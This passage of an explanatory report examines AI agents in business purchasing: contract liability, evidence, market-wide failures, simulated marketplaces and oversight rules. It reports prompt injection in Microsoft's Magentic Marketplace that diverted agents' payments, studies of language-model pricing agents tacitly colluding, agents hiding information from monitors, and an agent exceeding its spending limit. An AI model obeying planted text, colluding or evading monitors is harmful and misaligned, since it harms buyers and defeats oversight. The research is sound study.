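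The Model Law has a broader rule of the same kind. Under article 10, a firm that breaks the law isn't excused merely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL's guide extends this to breaking a contract.

### Who holds the evidence?

The Mondaq article argues that in many of these disputes, who pays will depend on who can prove what. For the cartons, several organisations would each hold part of the evidence.

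| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mandate and its history of changes | Food company | What the agent was allowed to do that day |
| The messages and the signed terms | Both firms | What the agents agreed and what the supplier saw |
| The buying agent's log | Food company or its provider | Whether the agent broke an instruction or never received one |
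| The selling agent's log and instructions | Supplier or its provider | Whether the supplier noticed the mistake or hoped to exploit one |
| Test results and known faults | Provider | Whether the provider knew that the agent could ignore limits |
| The payment instruction | Payment firm | Which credentials authorised the payment, and for how much |

The food company most needs the selling agent's log, which the supplier has. If the log contains the line "buyer appears to have misread the price, accept immediately", a court might treat it as proof that the supplier knew of the mistake, or it might decide that a program's notes aren't anyone's knowledge. But the food company would have to obtain the log first. US courts can order a party to hand over a wide range of documents before trial, while courts in many other countries order much less.

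UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that information about how a system works may be unavailable, particularly when an outside provider holds it and the law protects it from disclosure. Article 8 also does not change the ordinary rules of proof, so a firm that wants to escape a deal will usually have to prove the facts that allow it to.

The firms also cannot rely on running the agents again to see what happened, because an AI model may respond differently the second time. They have to capture the evidence when the deal is made. A framework contract could require both sides to keep their logs, instructions and software versions for a fixed period and to hand over the relevant parts once a dispute begins. They need to date each version of the instructions, because the Singapore court considered what the programmer knew at every point up to the trade.

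A firm's own records may also be used against it. If the food company's logs show that the agent overspent on three earlier orders and nobody reacted, the company will have trouble claiming that the fourth was unexpected. But it still needs those records, because without them it couldn't show that a limit of €0.42 existed.

### Should the law change?

The Model Law's drafters assumed that existing law can deal with unexpected results. Some thought a special rule unnecessary and possibly harmful, because it might interfere with national contract law and trade customs, so article 8 is optional. A special rule would also raise difficult questions about deals in which a person did part of the work. Existing law does handle some of these problems well, because a buying agent in 2026 can get a price obviously wrong just as a seller could in 1939.

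But existing law often depends on what a person knew, and when two agents deal with each other, nobody may have known anything. The majority in *Quoine* could look to a programmer's knowledge because the programs were deterministic. Few firms would also pay lawyers and experts to investigate two AI systems over a €10,500 loss, so in practice whichever firm first suffered the loss would bear it.

A stricter rule would make deployers liable for whatever their agents do, even when the deployers were not careless. Deployers choose to use the agents, profit from them and set their limits. Counterparties could then rely on an agent's commitments without investigating the firm behind it, which is valuable when agents close deals in seconds. Attributing an agent's deals to its deployer already comes close to this for contracts, so a strict rule would make the biggest difference when an agent harms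 someone who has no contract with its deployer.

A rule with no exceptions rewards exploitation. A supplier could design its agent to confuse buying agents and then hold their owners to the resulting deals. Small firms would suffer most, because they can't inspect the model they rent and have little power to negotiate with its provider. Any strict rule for contracts would therefore need an exception like article 8, so that nobody profits from a mistake they noticed.

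Others would make providers share the loss. A provider can test a model before release, sees failures across many customers and can fix a fault for all of them at once. US courts have shown some willingness to allow claims against companies other than the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the legal agent of the employers that used the software. In May 2025, she let his age-discrimination claim go forward as a collective action. Neither decision found Workday liable.

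In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims in court.

The best argument against making providers pay for bad bargains is that they don't know what a good one would be. The provider doesn't know whether the food company needs cartons urgently enough to pay €0.62 or whether someone typed the wrong limit. A provider that had to insure every customer's purchases would charge for it, so careful customers would pay for careless ones. It seems fairer to hold providers responsible for failures they can control, such as software that ignores a spending limit, and to leave them out of disputes over how well an agent bargained.

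The most radical proposal would give agents their own legal status, so that an agent could own money, make contracts in its own name and pay for its mistakes, as a company does. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission didn't propose one. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea again in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI, without recommending it. Hadfield and Koh see the kind of legal infrastructure agents will need as an open question for economists.

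Legal status for agents might help where nobody can tell which firm an agent works for, or where no single firm controls it. It would also let a counterparty check what an agent owns in one register before dealing with it. For ordinary purchasing, though, it could easily make things worse. The food company could set up its buying agent as a separate legal person with €1,000 in the bank, and a supplier owed €31,000 would have nobody else to sue. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on the food company without making its software a legal person.

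## What can go wrong across a whole market of agents, and who could watch for it?

A market can fail even when every firm supervises its own agent well, because some problems show up only across many firms' dealings. In simulations, buyers' agents strongly favoured whoever made the first offer, and sellers' agents kept prices high without exchanging messages. Marketplace operators are in the best position to notice such problems, though some would profit from them. Competition authorities can do little about high prices that nobody agreed on. The EU's rules on human oversight mostly don't cover ordinary purchasing, and Singapore's framework is voluntary.

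Suppose the purchasing manager collects three rival quotes for the cartons, all about €0.42, and approves a deal at that price. If the suppliers' agents have learned not to undercut one another, and real competition would have brought the price down to €0.39, she has overpaid by €1,500. Her agent kept to its mandate, she checked the price as a careful buyer should, and an auditor would find no error in her records.

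### A simulated market of customers and businesses

Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* to study a whole market instead of a single negotiation. Each customer has an agent that searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for an order, and each business has an agent that answers and makes offers. The researchers invented all the data, including the customers' requests for Mexican food or home-improvement work. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

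A customer asked for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. Search results showed only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent had to ask the businesses' agents about the rest. The researchers calculated each customer's gain as

**value × fit − price**

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is set at twice the average price of the items, so a customer whose dish costs $11 on average values it at $22. If she pays $10 for it at a restaurant with the outdoor seating she asked for, she is $12 better off. If the restaurant lacks that seating, the full $10 counts as a loss because the food is treated as worthless. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

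Agents built on the leading commercial models and using an ordinary keyword search did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores features. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare, so they could evidently recognise a good offer once they had found one.

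In the restaurant market, giving the agents 100 search results instead of 3 reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted far more, but welfare still fell by about a fifth, according to Microsoft's own summary of *Magentic Marketplace*. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which gives the agent more text to handle and more chances to accept a poor offer early.

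### The first offer usually wins

In another test, agents choosing among three offers accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. *Magentic Marketplace* puts the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. But the advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the home-improvement market, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5 and the lowest in the test.

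These ratios are rough because the published percentages are consistent with only about 15 choices per model and market, so one or two different choices would change them a lot. Accepting the first offer is harmless if the others are no better, but it becomes a problem when a slower supplier has a better offer, or when suppliers learn that the first offer tends to win.

Suppose one carton supplier replies within a second and asks €0.42. Another takes a minute to check its factory's schedule and would have offered €0.39. The buying agent accepts €0.42, which is within its mandate, and the manager sees nothing wrong. If many buyers' agents behave like this, the second supplier learns to answer before checking the factory's schedule, and suppliers start spending money on faster replies instead of cheaper cartons.

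Purchasing departments already deal with this by asking for quotes by a deadline and opening them together. Ordinary code can do the same for an agent by holding all offers until the deadline and then presenting them in random order.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants, and some planted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly did too, although Gemini-2.5-Flash was vulnerable to the most aggressive planted instructions in the restaurant market. Agents running on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, often followed planted instructions and sent every payment to the cheating business. The two small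 models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

These results come from a consumer market with models from 2025, where neither the agents nor the businesses learned from one order to the next. The exact figures probably won't carry over to purchasing between firms. The danger from planted text may well carry over, because a supplier's catalogue can contain it as easily as a restaurant's description. The harm from long search results should matter less to a firm with a short list of approved suppliers. A preference for fast replies could matter more, since suppliers that serve the same buyers every month have time to notice it.

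### How prices stay high without an agreement

Pricing agents can reach a result similar to that of competitors who meet and fix a price, but without communicating or intending to restrict competition. Each agent only has to track what the others charge and account for how they would respond to a price cut.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put language-model agents in charge of four competing firms for 200 rounds. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. If each firm chose its most profitable price given the others' prices in a single round, all four would charge 1.33. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. In each round the agents set their prices at the same time, and each then saw all four prices and its own sales and profit. They couldn't send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting or cooperation.

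At a price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, which is 0.14 more. But if the others respond and all four end up at the competitive price, each earns 0.08, which is 0.12 less than at 2.05. Two such rounds cost the firm more than it gained from its cut.

Economists express this as a minimum level of patience. Suppose a firm counts the next round's profit as a fraction δ of this round's, and one price cut would end high prices for good. Keeping the price at 2.05 is then better than cutting it to 1.50 if

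**δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54**

An agent instructed to think long-term would have a much higher δ than that. It has a reason to leave the price alone even if nobody has promised it anything.

Lee used an inexpensive model from each of four providers, set to the least reasoning the provider allowed, and ran each mix of models 20 times. The middle column below shows the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing that the firms captured.

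| Models running the four firms | Share of the extra profit | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT firms' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which left the firms with less profit than under competition and did not benefit their customers. Similarly, in four of the 20 Gemini runs, all four firms got stuck at 3.00, Gemini's opening price every time. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative result, although each firm was earning less than half of the competitive profit.

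Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, looked for the cause. They had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds, again with no messages and no suggestion to collude, and prices ended up above the competitive level. They then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. With that sentence, the agent set substantially higher prices. Trying to avoid price wars was therefore part of the cause, at least for GPT-4. An August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

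The agents in Lee's markets may have kept prices high partly out of inertia. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A rival could often have taken their customers without retaliation, so the threat of retaliation can't fully explain the high prices. Buyers pay the same whether the agents are cautious or have stopped reacting.

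### What makes high prices more or less likely

Small changes in an agent's instructions can matter a lot. Fish and colleagues reminded some agents that a lower price usually sells more, and reminded others to protect profit. Both groups charged more than the competitive price, but the agents reminded about profit charged considerably more. A firm's lawyer could read either instruction and find nothing to object to.

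How a firm connects its agent to the market can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally pushes prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could still keep prices high. Other agents saw summaries of past results and only occasionally chose a range of prices for the software to draw from. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding rivals' prices would be enough to bring prices down.

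Researchers disagree about whether it helps if competitors use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent had a short-term goal, and to 7% when one could see less market data than the other. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues recommend policies that encourage a diversity of algorithms.

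Lee's results give less reason for optimism. Mixed-model markets captured 31% of the extra profit on average and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini agents to a DeepSeek market seemed to raise prices a lot. The market with one agent from each provider had clearly lower prices than the average single-model market, but none of the other mixes differed convincingly once Lee allowed for the number of comparisons. A regulator that simply asked for more variety could push prices up if the new model starts with high prices.

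The number of sellers probably also matters. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the four Claude agents in Lee's market charged about 43% too much, so whether four sellers are enough to keep prices down may depend on the model and the market.

The biggest difference between the experiments and dealings between firms is that suppliers usually can't see one another's prices. When a carton supplier sends a buyer a quote, its rivals may never learn what it was, which should make silent coordination much harder. An online marketplace that displays every supplier's current price would recreate the experiments' conditions, and so might a provider that runs agents for several competing suppliers and lets them learn from shared data.

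Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in towns with two competitors rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### When many firms use the same model

Suppose 100 firms each use a buying agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If all 100 agents run on one model and fail for the same reason, they all fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

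In both cases, each firm's records show about one bad day in 100, so an auditor at the food company couldn't tell from them whether the company has an ordinary problem or is part of a much larger one. The two cases differ for a supplier, which can usually cope with one customer ordering ten times too many cartons but not with 100 customers doing so on the same morning.

Agents might fail together because a provider's update changes how they all read a date, or because planted text that fools one agent also fools all the others built on the same model. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a single planted instruction could have redirected the payments of every customer whose agent ran on GPT-4o. Agents might also cause a failure by making the same choice at the same time. If they all respond to news of a paper shortage by ordering three months of stock, they create the shortage, even though each order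 was sensible given what the firm knew.

The closest historical example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues cite in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). Automated trading programs reacting to one another are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in US share prices. Those programs were much simpler than AI agents, and much faster. Carton orders also move more slowly than share trades, so there would be more time to stop a run on cartons if someone saw it.

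### What a marketplace operator could do

Where firms deal through a marketplace, its operator can see prices, offers and orders from many firms at once. It can compare them without reading any firm's private mandate, and it can change the rules for everyone.

An operator could start by admitting only agents with a signed credential from an identified firm, and requiring a deposit against orders the firm fails to honour. It could also test each agent in a simulated market before letting it trade. A test would catch an agent that obeys planted instructions, but would be worse at predicting whether the agent will help keep prices high, because in Lee's experiments that depended on which other models were present.

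Rate limits give people time to react. The operator might cap the number of orders a firm can place in an hour, and pause trading in a product when orders suddenly reach ten times their usual level. US stock exchanges introduced similar pauses for individual shares after the flash crash. The cap has to apply to each firm, not each agent, or a firm could get around it by running more agents. A pause also hurts a buyer with a real emergency, so the operator would need someone on duty who can approve exceptions.

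Reputation systems, familiar from online shopping, record how often a firm delivers late or ends up in a dispute. They work well for late deliveries, which buyers notice, but would be much worse at catching a selling agent that gets high prices from weak buying agents, because those buyers may leave satisfied. A firm with a bad record may also come back under another name unless the operator checks who owns it.

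Enforcing rules seems to work better than writing them into agents' instructions. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied pairs of agents that decided how much of several goods to produce. Left alone, the agents often divided the market, each supplying a good that the other avoided. The researchers then added a control program that checked the public results for signs of coordination, applied penalties from a published list and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

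The 90 runs under each set of rules covered six combinations of models, so the result doesn't depend on a single provider. But the researchers were testing their own framework, in a market with two firms where the program had all the relevant information. A real operator wouldn't know the suppliers' costs, and would struggle to tell whether two firms were coordinating or each specialising in the product it was better at making. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite research showing that agents can hide information in messages that look harmless, which a simple monitor would miss.

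Marketplace operators may not want to monitor agents closely. An operator that charges 2% of every sale earns more when prices are high, and one that trades in its own marketplace competes with the firms it supervises. A strict operator might lose members to a laxer one. Some outside body would need to check the operators, or at least have access to their data. No marketplace operator supervises agents that meet on the open internet.

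### Registers and shared incident reports

A public register could link each agent to the firm that deploys it and the model it runs on. Suppliers could then find out who answers for an agent. A regulator could also learn from the register that, for example, 60 of the 100 largest packaging buyers depend on the same model, which none of them could discover from its own records.

Hadfield and Koh treat this as part of the broader question of what institutions markets of agents will need. Human markets depend on being able to identify the other party and hold someone responsible in court. Hadfield and Koh discuss how agents could have traceable identities, and whether the law should hold only the people behind an agent responsible or, in some cases, the agent itself.

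An entry in a register of agents may be out of date within hours, because someone can copy an agent in seconds, change its instructions and connect it to another model. Dishonest firms won't register, so the register helps only if honest firms refuse to deal with unregistered agents. It also identifies who runs an agent but doesn't show whether the agent behaves well. For ordinary purchases, it may be enough to register the firm and hold it responsible for every agent it uses, which is close to what contract law already does.

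Shared incident reports would help with failures that look minor to each firm. Suppose ten firms in a market of 100 each find and correct one order with the day and month reversed. If all ten reported the error to the same place, someone could see that the errors began after the same software update and warn the other 90 firms.

Firms have good reasons to keep quiet, though. A report may embarrass them, help the other side in a lawsuit or reveal what they were willing to pay. Sharing details among competitors could even make it easier for them to coordinate prices. Keppo and colleagues found higher prices when both agents had full market data. They also note that the US Justice Department targeted information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Firms should therefore report to a neutral body that removes names and prices before publishing.

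### Competition authorities and sector regulators

A competition authority can demand documents from every firm in a market, which no firm or marketplace can do. Its difficulty is usually legal, because laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement or some other contact between competitors, and the agents in these experiments had none. Charging a high price because you expect your rivals to do the same is mostly lawful for people too.

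Authorities have a stronger case when people helped cause the high prices. Competitors may have given confidential data to the same provider, for example, or chosen an agent because it avoids undercutting. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He meant that a firm needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works. A firm that uses a language model may find this hard, since not even the model's developer can fully explain why it set a particular price.

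It would also be hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, the firms with Gemini agents pulled the price up but earned less than their Claude or DeepSeek rivals, which charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. An authority would have to decide whether to punish the firms that raised prices but gained relatively little, or the firms that earned more but had only charged slightly less than their rivals.

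Authorities could instead test pricing agents before or after firms deploy them. One advantage over investigating executives is that an authority can run the same agent through the same market hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Bichler and colleagues warn that checking the model and its instructions isn't enough. The test would need to reproduce the data the agent sees, how often it changes prices and, on Lee's evidence, the agents it is likely to compete with. Any change to the model could make the results out of date.

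Prevention may be more practical. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give competitors' pricing systems more similar goals. Authorities could also limit how much current price data competitors receive. But buyers use the same data to compare offers, and it is hard to hide prices from competitors while showing them to buyers when anyone can send an agent that claims to be a buyer.

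Industry regulators know more about what normal trading looks like. Financial supervisors already receive detailed trading records and can order firms to improve their controls. The carton trade has no such supervisor, and setting one up for every kind of purchase would cost far more than most mistakes in this area. Watching for shared failures is easier to justify for goods such as medicines or electricity, where a day's disruption could hurt people who never dealt with an agent.

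### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose treating agents' dealings as a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They ask whether someone designed this economy or it emerged on its own, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
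| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed | A test market in which agents trade with play money | A supervised marketplace where agents place real orders within set limits |
| Emerged | Agents exchanging computing credits that nobody outside accepts | Firms' agents buying from each other on the open internet |

The table's examples are illustrations. Tomašev and colleagues think that, without a change of course, we will end up in the bottom right corner, with a large, unplanned agent economy closely tied to the rest of the economy. They argue that people can't supervise thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. Their proposals include separate market segments, auctions that divide resources fairly, and a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The separate segments and exchange controls would slow the spread of damage if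 trading among agents collapsed.

They also worry about inequality. Agents can negotiate repeatedly at almost no cost, so small advantages in each deal can add up, and the firms with the most capable agents and the most computing power would benefit most. They call this rapid, repeated bargaining high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading in shares.

The special currency is a problem for ordinary purchasing because the carton supplier has to pay for paper and wages in euros. If the supplier can freely exchange the agents' currency for euros, a crash in the agent economy will spread to the ordinary one. If it can't, it has little reason to accept the currency. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, and that no single firm can create the barriers because permeability depends on what everyone does. A firm that agrees to trade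 only inside a slow, supervised market may lose business to one that doesn't.

A designed market makes more sense as a place for trials. The food company could let its agent negotiate non-binding deals with suppliers' agents for a month, and only then allow real orders, with a low limit at first. This would reveal mistakes that appear when many agents meet, but probably not those that appear only once real money is at stake and suppliers have a reason to exploit them.

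### What public rules require now

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

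Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If something serious goes wrong, they must tell the provider and the authorities.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already need safety checks under other EU laws.

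Neither date will probably apply to the food company's buying agent. The high-risk list covers areas such as recruitment, education, policing, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, where a bad decision can harm someone's safety or fundamental rights. Paying too much for cartons doesn't cause that kind of harm. But an agent that chooses between individual freelance designers might count as a recruitment system, and a selling agent that decides whether a sole trader may buy on credit might count as a system for assessing a person's creditworthiness.

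Even for high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 deal with one system and the people responsible for it. Four suppliers could each have a trained supervisor, complete logs and a working stop button, and their agents could still keep prices high. The supervisors would have no reason to press the button, because their own firms would benefit from the high prices.

Singapore's framework covers ordinary business agents, but it is voluntary. IMDA asks firms to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends a gradual rollout and continued monitoring. Most of this advice is about how an organisation manages its own agents, and the framework does not make any authority responsible for comparing agents across a market.
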